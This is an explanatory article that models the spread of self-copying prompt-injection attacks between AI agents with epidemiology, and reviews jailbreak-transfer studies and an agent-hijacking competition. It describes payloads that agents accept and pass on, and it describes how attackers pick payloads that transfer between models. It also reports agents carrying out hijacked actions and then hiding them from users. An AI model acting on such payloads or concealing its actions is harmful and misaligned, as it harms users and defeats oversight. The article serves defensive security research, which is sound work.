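# Attack transfer between AI models and the threshold for an AI epidemic

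## Epidemic thresholds, software monocultures and attacks that spread between AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to read material such as emails, web pages and files and act on it, for example by answering a message, updating a record or handing a document to another agent. Since agents read what other agents write, an attacker can try to plant text that makes one agent send the same text on to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* that this is possible in the laboratory. Whether such an attack stops after a few agents or reaches thousands is a separate question. Epidemiologists have had tools for answering such questions since the 1920s, and computer security researchers borrowed them around 2000 to study Internet worms.

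Here, the payload is the text, image or file that carries an attack from one agent to another. An agent is infected when it accepts the payload, acts on it and passes it on. An agent that reads the payload but ignores it is not infected, nor is one that misbehaves but doesn't pass the payload on.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes. The susceptible fraction, s, is the probability that the payload infects a random agent among those it reaches. If each infected agent in an office of 100 agents that exchange messages exposes five others, picked at random, before somebody cleans it, then R = 5s.

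If the payload works on 40 of the 100 agents, s is 0.4 and R is 2, so one infection leads to two, then four, then eight. If it works on only 10, s is 0.1 and R is 0.5, and the chain averages two infections in total, including the first. The epidemic threshold is R = 1, which corresponds to s = 0.2 when each infected agent exposes five others and s = 1/k when it exposes k. The number of exposures therefore matters as much as the susceptible fraction. If each infected agent writes to 50 others, an outbreak can keep going once the payload works on more than one in fifty recipients.

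R is an average, and chance has a large effect in the early stages. At s = 0.4, the first agent still has about an 8% chance of infecting none of its five contacts (0.6^5). Below the threshold, chance can produce a cluster of several infections, but each generation is on average smaller than the one before.

The susceptible fraction also changes during an outbreak, because infected agents may become immune. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, a study of COVID-19 in New York City, uses the usual formula, which multiplies the reproduction number in a fully susceptible population, R, by the share still susceptible, s. Setting the product to 1 gives the share that must be immune to stop transmission, which is 1 − 1/R. This share is 67% for a reproduction number of 3, 80% for 5 and 95% for 20, according to *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not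 a Realistic Target*. In the office example, R would be 5 if the payload worked on all 100 agents, so more than 80 of them would have to become immune to bring s below 0.2.

The remaining agents would then be fairly safe, even though nothing in them resists the payload, because most of the exposures that could have kept a chain going would land on immune agents. This protection is called herd immunity. The review *Herd immunity* (2011) notes that some authors use the term simply for the proportion who are immune, but the sense that matters for spread between agents is the threshold.

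The classic epidemic model, which Kermack and McKendrick introduced in 1927, sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered. It assumes that recovery brings lasting immunity, according to *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*. In the office with s = 0.4, such an outbreak starts to shrink once 20 of the 40 vulnerable agents have been infected, because R has then dropped to 1. If it takes off, it ends after infecting about 32 of the 40, according to the standard formula for final outbreak size. A second family of models returns the recovered to the susceptible pool, which suits many sexually transmitted diseases, the example given in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*. In these models, the same outbreak has no natural end and settles at around 20 infected agents at any one time, with new infections balancing recoveries.

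Which epidemic model fits an AI agent depends on what "cleaning" involves. Deleting the payload from an agent's memory doesn't change the underlying AI model, so the next copy can infect the agent again. A filter that blocks the payload, or a change to the AI model that makes it ignore the payload, works more like a vaccine.

### Code Red and the case for diverse software

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. Code Red, from 2001, is among the best documented. It exploited a programming error in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the error on June 18, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on July 12 but spread little, because every copy worked through the same lists of Internet addresses and kept reaching machines that were already infected or not vulnerable.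 On July 19 a variant appeared whose copies each generated their own random addresses. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted 359,104 infected hosts in less than 14 hours, with new infections peaking at more than 2,000 a minute.

The researchers counted IP addresses rather than computers, including each address once it had sent at least two probes to nonexistent machines on the networks they monitored. This method overcounts badly over longer periods because many providers keep giving the same computer a new address. Between August 2 and 16, the researchers saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but at most about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Machines that share an address are undercounted. They consider addresses a poor measure beyond 24 hours, so the figure for July 19 is much more reliable than the later totals.

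The worm sent its request to any address it picked, but it infected only machines running unpatched IIS. Some routers, modems and printers crashed or rebooted when they received the request, but the worm could not infect them because they lacked the flaw it exploited. Servers could recover with or without immunity. Rebooting a server removed the worm, which lived only in memory, but left the server open to reinfection. Installing the patch made it immune. On July 19 the probing was so heavy that the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

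In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the worm's spread with the standard growth curve for an epidemic in a finite population, da/dt = βa(1 − a). Here a is the share of vulnerable machines infected, t is time in hours, and β is the number of others that one infected server infects per hour at the start, while nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The fit gave β = 1.8. At that rate, a server that stayed infected for ten hours would infect 18 others (R = 18), as long as nearly all vulnerable machines were still uninfected.

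Moore and colleagues also observed about 11 probes per second from each infected machine, or roughly 40,000 an hour. These led to fewer than two infections an hour, so about one probe in 22,000 succeeded. Only a tiny fraction of the addresses the worm reached were susceptible, but the epidemic still came close to saturation within a day because there were so many exposures.

Code Red also provided something like an experiment, because it stopped spreading at midnight on July 19, as programmed, and restarted on August 1 with the same code. This time β was about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues infer that a little under 40% as many servers were vulnerable as in July. A survey by Moore and colleagues suggests a smaller drop. They revisited a random sample of the originally infected machines each day and found that 32% were patched when the second outbreak began. Some Internet providers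 had also blocked web traffic to slow the worm, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

Machines that never ran the vulnerable program slow a worm, just as patched machines do. Geer (2004) applied this idea of herd immunity to software in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a debate with Scott Charney of Microsoft. Most of a worm's attempts fail in a mixed population, but one flaw exposes nearly everyone in a monoculture, where nearly everyone runs the same system. Simulations by O'Donnell and Sethu, in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation*, support the mechanism. Even scattering different programs at random over a network raised the infectiousness that a virus needs to persist, and placing them deliberately raised it further.

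Bruce Schneier co-wrote a 2003 paper that named Microsoft as the most dangerous monoculture, but he later criticized the analysis in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He argued that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, and that this is why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. The security expert Marcus Ranum had made the same point about differences between computers earlier, and Geer had replied that a monoculture does not require identical machines, only "going above a critical threshold of common vulnerability". The two positions are compatible in terms of R. Differences in configuration lower s, but they prevent an epidemic only if they lower it below 1/k, and for Code Red s stayed far above 1/k.

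Schneier also objects that one system that experts have locked down may be safer than two that nobody knows well. He argues that buyers can get only a little diversity, and that two products are barely better than one. The arithmetic supports that last point. With five exposures, two equally common products that share no flaw give s = 0.5 and R = 2.5, and it takes more than five such products to bring R below the threshold. He adds that a mixed network offers an attacker more ways in. This is true of break-ins but has little bearing on spread, since a worm that exploits a flaw in a rare product has few systems to infect.

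*Risks of Monoculture*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a further limit of diversity. Diversity helps against errors in particular programs but not against attacks on a protocol, the shared rules that every machine must follow to communicate.

### Weaknesses that models learn

Code Red depended on a specific error in a specific program. A language model has few such identifiable errors, because its behavior comes from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Its readiness to follow a planted instruction is part of what it has learned. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and they all want models that follow instructions in ordinary language. Two models from rival companies can therefore share a weakness even if they share no code. In this respect, the weakness may be more like a flaw in a protocol than a flaw in one product.

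Ordinary software offers a milder precedent. Geer describes flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, that affected many suppliers' products because almost all of them used the same compiler for the underlying data format. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* also drops the assumption that different products have separate flaws, and examines how best to distribute products that share some flaws.

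Counting products or vendors therefore does not give the susceptible fraction for an AI epidemic. In the office example, if ten companies each supply a tenth of the agents and an attacker finds a payload that works on one company's model, market share alone gives s = 0.1 and R = 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. If the payload also works on the models of two other companies, s is 0.3 and R is 1.5, and the outbreak grows. The count can also overstate s, because two agents that run the same model may have different filters and permissions, so that a payload infects one and fails on the other. Ranum made the same point about Windows machines.

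A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, if a bookshop's assistant is trained never to give away the ending of a novel, a wording that gets the ending out of it is a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. An agent summarizing restaurant reviews might read a review that asks for the word "pineapple" at the end of every summary, and add it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "prompt injection" more broadly in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST. According to the OECD's summary, their categories include both direct and indirect prompt injection, and the restaurant review is an example of the indirect kind. Indirect injection matters most for spread because agents infect one another through what they read.

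An optimized adversarial input is a text or image that an automated search has found by testing changes against a model, often with access to its weights. For example, the search might alter a photograph of a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until an image classifier labels it a toaster. A single hidden text can be a jailbreak, a prompt injection and an optimized input at once, because "jailbreak" describes what an input achieves, "prompt injection" describes how it arrives, and "optimized" describes how someone found it.

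Transfer occurs when an attack found on one model, the source model, also works on another, the target model. If a second company's classifier also labels the altered cat image as a toaster, the attack has transferred.

Models can also be related by descent. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A museum might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its own letters so that it answers visitors in the museum's tone, while nearly everything else about the model's behavior stays the same. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A small model might learn to answer cooking questions from 100,000 answers that a larger model wrote. The student can belong to a different company and differ from its teacher in size and design, so the two may appear unrelated in a list of vendors.

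## What counts as an infection, and what a transfer rate measures

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from jailbreak studies, which count how often a model complies with requests it should refuse. A compliant answer isn't an infection, because nothing has reached another agent.

### Accepting, acting and passing on

An attack can fail at any of the three stages of infection: accepting, acting and passing on. An agent accepts a payload if it treats the text as instructions, not just as material to read. It passes the payload on only if the copy works. Suppose a payload reaches all 100 agents in the office example. If 80 accept it, 72 of those 80 act on it and 36 of those 72 pass it on, the susceptible fraction is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

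If each infected agent exposes two others, R is 0.72 and the outbreak dies out. Someone who mistook the acceptance rate of 0.8 for the susceptible fraction would calculate R = 1.6 and predict an epidemic.

The multiplication only works with conditional probabilities. The 0.9, for example, is the share of accepting agents that then act. Some studies instead report the share of all agents that reaches each stage, which here would be 0.80, 0.72 and 0.36. In that case, 0.36 is already the susceptible fraction, and multiplying all three would give 0.21, which is much too low.

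A jailbreak rate can also understate the risk, because models learn to refuse harmful requests, and copying a paragraph into a report doesn't look harmful. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentWorm*, a laboratory study of a self-copying attack, that their attack was not a conventional jailbreak, because the agents treated the planted text as a legitimate change to their settings. A jailbreak rate is therefore only a rough proxy for the acceptance stage, and it doesn't measure whether the agent passes anything on.

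*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows that a payload can fail to spread even after an assistant accepts it. In its simulations, each person has an assistant that reads and writes documents but cannot contact other assistants. To spread, a payload has to survive in one assistant's memory, reappear in a document that the assistant later writes for an unrelated purpose, and enter the memory of the next assistant that reads that document. Assistants also summarize and paraphrase, so copies made from memory get worse with each step. The susceptible fraction can therefore be lower for the fifth agent in a chain than for the first, even if all five run the same model.

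The same study separates assistants that read the attacker's original document from those that got the payload from another assistant's document. Only the latter are evidence of spread. The distinction matters because an earlier experiment with social media posts, which the study reviews, never reached a second step.

A payload often combines an instruction to copy itself with an instruction to do something harmful, and an agent may follow only the copying instruction. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". A filter stops these agents from carrying out the harmful command, but they still send the payload to others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a carrier could become harmful later if somebody changes its permissions.

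Carriers count as infected when calculating R, because they have acted on the instruction to copy and they infect others. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected only if the harmful command also runs, which makes sense for measuring damage but leaves carriers out. Suppose 16 of the 36 agents that pass on the payload in the office are carriers. The stricter count then gives a susceptible fraction of 0.20 instead of 0.36 and, with four exposures, an R of 0.8 instead of 1.44.

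### Three meanings of "40% transfer"

Suppose a study finds that attacks transfer from one model to others 40% of the time. At least three situations could produce this average, and they lead to very different outbreaks.

| What the 40% describes | Models infected after one exposure | After three exposures to the same payload |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing: 40% of models always fall, and the others never do | 40% | 40% |
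| Leaky: every model falls in 40% of exposures | 40% | 78% |
| Payload-dependent: 40% of payloads work on every model, and the others on none | All or none | All or none |

The 78% is 1 − 0.6³, since a model stays uninfected only if it resists all three times.

"All-or-nothing" and "leaky" are terms from vaccine research. Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, explain that a vaccine with 80% efficacy might be all-or-nothing, protecting 80% of recipients completely and the other 20% not at all, or leaky, cutting everyone's risk by 80% at each exposure. The two are indistinguishable if every recipient has exactly one exposure, but they differ when exposures are repeated, as Edlefsen (2014) shows in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*. In his example, a leaky vaccine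 that halves the risk per exposure protects about half of the people who have one exposure, but only about 0.2% of those who have nine (0.5⁹).

All-or-nothing and leaky protection give the same reproduction number, so an outbreak starts in much the same way under either, but its later course differs. Lee and colleagues simulated a disease with a reproduction number of 2.5 in a population where half had received a vaccine with 60% efficacy. By the end, 50% of the population had caught the disease if the vaccine was all-or-nothing, and 63% if it was leaky.

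The gap is much larger in the office example, because no agent there starts with a higher risk than the leaky 40%. With five exposures per infected agent and 40% transfer, R is 2 under both all-or-nothing and leaky susceptibility. If cleaned agents become immune, an outbreak that takes off infects about 32 agents in the all-or-nothing case, as calculated earlier, because 60 agents are never at risk. The same formula gives about 80 in the leaky case.

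Real vaccines probably lie between the two extremes, according to *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response*, and AI agents likely do too. A payload can consistently work on one model and fail on another, which is the all-or-nothing pattern. But a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of this randomness by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. When the model answered each request once, none of their three scoring methods detected any compliance. When it answered each request 100 times, one of the methods, a language model used as a judge, detected at least one compliant answer for 50% of the requests, and the other two gave higher figures. An informal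 check by hand gave about 42%.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues note that a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. However, the chance per attempt can't be inferred from the overall result with much confidence. A result of 50% after 100 attempts could mean that every request had a 0.7% chance of success each time, or that some requests had a much higher chance and others had none. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each attempt.

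AI researchers can test repeated exposure more easily than epidemiologists can. Lee and colleagues note that finding out how a vaccine fails is very difficult because it requires repeated, known exposures of the same people. Anyone with access to a model can expose a thousand fresh copies of it to the same payload.

### An average over payloads can hide the dangerous one

The payload-dependent case is different because the average doesn't describe any actual outbreak. If 40% of payloads work on every model and the rest work on none, and each infected agent exposes five others, then R averages 2 across payloads, but each outbreak has an R of either 5 or 0, depending on which payload the attacker releases.

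The same problem arises in a less extreme example with 11 equally common model families. A family is a group of closely related models that are vulnerable to the same payloads. Each payload always works on the family where the attacker found it. Its average transfer rate to the other ten families is 0.2, and each infected agent exposes four others.

If every payload works on exactly two of the ten other families, each can infect three of the 11 families, including its own. The susceptible fraction is 3/11, or 0.27, and R is 1.09 for every payload, barely above the threshold of 1. Many such outbreaks would die out by chance, and one that took off would infect only about 4% of all agents if cleaned agents became immune.

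Now suppose that one payload in five works on all the families, and each of the other four works only on its own family. The average transfer rate is still 0.2, and the average R is still 1.09. But R is 4 for the universal payload, which would infect about 98% of all agents, and 0.36 for each of the others, which would quickly die out.

An attacker who can test payloads before releasing one will choose a universal payload, so the average transfer rate matters less than the highest rates. A small study can easily miss those. If one payload in five is universal, a researcher who tests five at random has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of picking no universal ones, and one who tests ten still has an 11% chance.

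How much real payloads differ is an empirical question, but success rates vary widely between attack methods. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a language-model judge found that a method based on persuasion succeeded on all 50 requests with Vicuna-7B and on 22% with Llama 2-7B. By the same judge's scoring, a method that translates requests into less common languages succeeded on only 6% with Vicuna. These rates don't rank the methods fairly, because the methods had different numbers of attempts and the other two ways of scoring gave very different rates. Each method also covers many separate inputs. Still, a defender would learn little about any one method or model from the average over all eight methods and three models, which was 27%.

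### What a measurement has to record

Researchers mostly use an automated judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested small models and concluded that weak judging inflates success rates and that the choice of judge can matter more than the attack itself.

The most extreme example comes from Nguyen and colleagues' translation attacks. Their success rate was 96%, the highest of the eight methods, under a judge that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7%, the lowest, under a language-model judge instructed in detail to check whether the answer was specific and convincing. Answers from one model, Vicuna, explain the gap. In 31 of 50 cases, it just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to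 an attacker. The study covers three small open models and has no independent human labels for the answers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels. On 330 answers that were not outright refusals, people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes reported by one widely used judge, from JailbreakBench. Mu's other figures imply that this judge reported about 85 successes, of which only about 55 were correct, while people found 73. The judge's overall success rate was not far off because the real successes it missed partly offset the false ones, but many of its individual verdicts were wrong. This is a bigger problem for a transfer rate than for a simple success rate, because a transfer rate depends on knowing which attacks worked on both models.

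Judges can understate success as well as overstate it. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a classifier built for the task counted about 17% too many successes on 596 answers labeled by people, while three general language models used as judges identified only 6% to 65% of the real successes. A study should therefore name its judge and check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

Attack success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three current definitions: the average over several attempts, the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the share for which at least one variant of the attack succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the average over ten attempts is 10%, while the chance of at least one success is 65%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts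 can even reverse a comparison between methods. Nguyen and colleagues found one method 32 percentage points ahead of another on Vicuna, but 50 points behind after such a change.

When a study's transfer rate is used to calculate the reproduction number R, each exposure in the calculation must include the same number of attempts as the rate does. Suppose an infected agent sends three messages to each of two other agents, and each message has an independent 40% chance of infecting its recipient. Each recipient then has a 78.4% chance of infection, and R is 2 × 0.784 = 1.57. Treating the six messages as six exposures at 78.4% would give an R of 4.7, which is too high because the 78.4% already includes all three messages to a recipient.

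Repeated samples also show how uncertain a rate is. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) took ten answers to each input in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* because they consider a single answer too unreliable. Even 20 trials give an imprecise estimate. If four of 20 agents become infected, the 95% confidence interval for the susceptible fraction is about 6% to 44%, so with five exposures R could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2.

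It is easier to check whether an agent passed on a payload than whether an answer was harmful. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) put a random string of characters into the planted text and tracked whether agents running on each of five models saw it, stored it, relayed it and executed the instruction. This shows the stage at which an agent stopped the attack, which a single success rate can't do. But the string can survive even if the rest of the payload no longer works. The more direct test is to give the copy to a fresh agent and see whether that agent becomes infected too.

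A usable record would therefore have a separate entry for each payload on each target model. For example, an entry might record that payload 7, found on model A, was sent in a single message to each of 200 fresh agents running model B. Of these agents, 120 accepted it, 100 acted on it and 60 passed it on, including 15 that did not carry out the harmful action. Of the 60 copies, 45 infected another fresh agent. The entry would also state that copies were identified by string matching and that 50 verdicts were checked by hand.

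## How often attacks on one model work on another

The most direct evidence on transfer between agents comes from prompt injections, which reach an agent the same way a spreading payload does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents and a follow-up test of whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others.

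### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped design it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent does an ordinary task for a user and reads one piece of text that the attacker controls. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has written one of the emails. The attack works if the assistant marks a different email, about an important contract deadline, as read and leaves that email out of its summary. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools such as email or payment systems, in 15 it writes code, and in eight it operates a computer through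 screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid it from the user. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's final message. An infected agent doesn't have to hide anything, so the success rates understate how often agents did what attackers wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5%, but it carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid about half of those actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. It hid about 24% of its harmful actions, which implies that it acted in roughly 2% of attempts. Hiding still helps an attack spread, because a user who notices nothing will leave the agent running, and it can expose more agents.

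The researchers also sorted the attempts into about two dozen broad strategies. Success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% across strategies and from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, so the model seems to have mattered more than the strategy. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. The correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

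### Transfer rates by target and by source

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four of the 15 models can't read screenshots, so the researchers ran only 2,449 of the attacks on them.

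Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, was the most vulnerable, with 53% of the attacks succeeding. The rate was 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2's rate was 35% without reasoning and 30% with it.

These totals include attacks that participants had found on the target itself, which matters most for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% rate represents about 67 successes. The pool contained 44 attacks found on Opus, and at least half of them worked on it again, so attacks found on other models succeeded at most about 45 times in 2,635 tries, or 1.7%. Gemini 3 Pro needs no such correction because nobody attacked it in the competition.

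The transfer matrix, with source models as rows, shows large differences between source models that the totals don't. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries on every other model, and attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 12% to 69%. Attacks from Qwen3 VL succeeded in 0% of tries on Opus and 1% on Sonnet, but in 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 fell in between, working more than 10% of the time on every model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time.

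An attack that works on a resistant model will therefore probably work on a weak one, but the reverse is rarely true. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on resistant models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while those on weak models often rely on simpler tricks that fail on better-trained models.

Such attacks are harder to find. At the competition's success rates, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra attempts could be worthwhile for an attacker who wants a payload to spread through a mixed population, because the reproduction number depends on the matrix row for the model where the attacker found the payload.

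### How reliable the competition's transfer rates are

The row for Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks. If they were independent, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. They were not fully independent, because participants reused ideas and the pool can include up to nine attacks on the same scenario. If the 44 attacks are only as informative as 20 independent ones, the margin grows to about 22 points. The measured rate of zero for Qwen attacks on Opus is more precise. None of the 276 attempts succeeded, so the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%.

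The mix of scenarios may also exaggerate the difference between rows. In the main rounds, participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios but Opus in only 13. The attacks that worked on Opus therefore come mostly from scenarios where even the most resistant model could be hijacked, and these scenarios may be easy to attack on every model. Comparing attacks that worked on Opus with attacks that worked on Qwen in the same scenarios would show how much of the gap remains.

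The totals by target have a different problem, which is that weaker models supplied most of the attacks in the pool. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two Nova models, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1) contributed 1,460 of the 2,679 attacks, while Opus contributed less than 2%. So Gemini 3 Pro has an overall rate of 16% even though attacks from Opus worked on it at least 44% of the time. The 16% is the success rate of an attack picked at random from this pool, and an attacker would not pick at random.

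The source labels are also imprecise, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. A participant might develop an attack on Grok, refine it on GPT-5 and then succeed with it on Opus. The matrix would list it as an Opus attack, even though the participant had already selected it for working on several models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the measured transfer rates.

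Failed reruns can instead make the measured transfer rate too low. Many attacks did not work a second time even on the model where they had first succeeded. Suppose 100 attacks have each worked once on model A, but only 40 are reliable and the other 60 work on A one time in six. A rerun on A would then give 40 + 10 = 50 successes on average. If the reliable attacks also work on model B and the others never do, the measured transfer rate is 40%, even though every reliable attack transfers. An attacker could find the reliable attacks by testing each one several times, so a transfer rate based on single successes can be too low for the attacks they would release.

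The test conditions generally favored attackers, who could see the conversation before the injected text and knew which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters they run in front of their models. Reasoning, which made Kimi K2 somewhat more resistant, was off for most models.

The rerun also kept each scenario fixed and changed only the model. A payload that moves between agents encounters different tasks, tools and surrounding text at every step, so it has to transfer across situations as well as models. And the attacks didn't have to copy themselves, so the competition covers only the first two stages of infection.

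### Near-identical attacks on many models

Dziemian and colleagues searched for successful attacks with almost the same wording, using software to compare them by meaning and group the closest matches. The largest group contained 63 attacks from one participant. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which is some evidence of transfer across situations.

The 63 attacks can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so they don't show that one text worked everywhere. The participant also changed a few words to fit each scenario, and a payload that spreads by itself has no person to make such edits. Still, one template that needs so little adjustment is a warning that broadly effective payloads may exist. Four smaller groups each covered three to eight scenarios and five to nine models.

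At the other extreme, the researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. These make up about a third of the Qwen attacks in the pool. Attacks with the same source can therefore differ greatly in how many other models they work on.

### Earlier rounds and newer models

In an earlier and larger Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the company's public tests, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. This wide range is consistent with the later matrix, where the rate depends heavily on which two models are involved.

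Gray Swan plans to repeat the prompt injection competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. Newer models already have published success rates for prompt injection, but these are not transfer rates. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. It was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. For the other two, Terra and Luna, it was 30.4% and 43.9%.

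A population of agents is therefore likely to include models with very different levels of resistance, even if all the models are recent. Sol and Luna, which come from the same company and generation, differ by a factor of two.

The figures for Sol also help distinguish leaky from all-or-nothing susceptibility. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 38% of cases (1 − 0.969¹⁵), almost twice the reported 20.0%. Some cases must therefore be much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts add less than the leaky formula predicts.

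### Jailbreaks optimized on one open model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tested jailbreaks on a wider range of targets, using Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, as the source model and sending the attacks to 45 others. They started with 169 plain-language prompts, each presenting a harmful request as something more acceptable. An automated search with access to the source model's internals then altered the prompts, and the researchers converted the results back into text. The attacks therefore combine plain-language jailbreaks with optimized inputs.

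The search produced two versions of each attack. For the first, it looked for prompts with the highest chance of success on Qwen2.5-14B. For the second, it favored prompts where small changes had a large effect on the source model's behavior. The table shows results for ten of the 45 targets, with the original prompts' success rate where Wu and colleagues report it.

| Target | Original prompts | Version built for success | Version built for sensitivity | Average of the two versions |
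|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 13.7% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 16.1% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 25.5% | 40.3% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 28.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 38.2% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 23.8% | 18.8% | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.5% | 29.2% | 37.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.5% | 48.4% | 64.6% | 56.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39.6% | 53.5% | 76.1% | 64.8% |
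| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 10.2% | 57.4% | 78.0% | 67.7% |

In the full results, the average success rate is 46% across the 36 open targets and 32% across the nine closed ones. The original prompts already worked 22% of the time on the open targets, so the search accounts for only about half of the 46%. On Llama-3.2-11B and GLM-4-9B, the search made almost no difference on average. The closed models have no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is due to the search on Qwen.

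The ten open Qwen targets had an average rate of 48%, hardly more than the 46% for other open models. But the original prompts had worked less often on the Qwen models, so the rate rose more within the family, by 32 percentage points compared with 22. Wu and colleagues caution that their experiment does not separate the effect of family from differences in size, training or filtering.

Their "transfer success rate" also differs from the transfer rate as defined here, because it counts every attack they optimized on Qwen2.5-14B, including those that failed there. The version built for success worked on 72% of tries on Qwen and 16% on Sonnet. The share of Qwen successes that transferred could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if no attack worked on both models, to 22% (16/72), if every attack that worked on Sonnet also worked on Qwen. Another experiment in the paper gives 42% instead of 72% for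 the same version on Qwen, which would raise the upper limit to 38%.

An automated judge rated each answer as safe or unsafe without access to the request. With 169 attacks, the margin of error around 21% is about six percentage points, not counting any mistakes by the judge. The paper gives no error bars.

The published figures also contain patterns that are unlikely in measured data. For all 45 targets, the gap between the two versions is an even number of tenths of a percentage point, though about half should be odd. In a separate set of results for attacks optimized on each open model in turn, the gap is exactly 14.4 points for 21 of 37 models. Whatever the cause, nobody should use these rates in a calculation until another team has repeated the experiment, which the published code should make possible.

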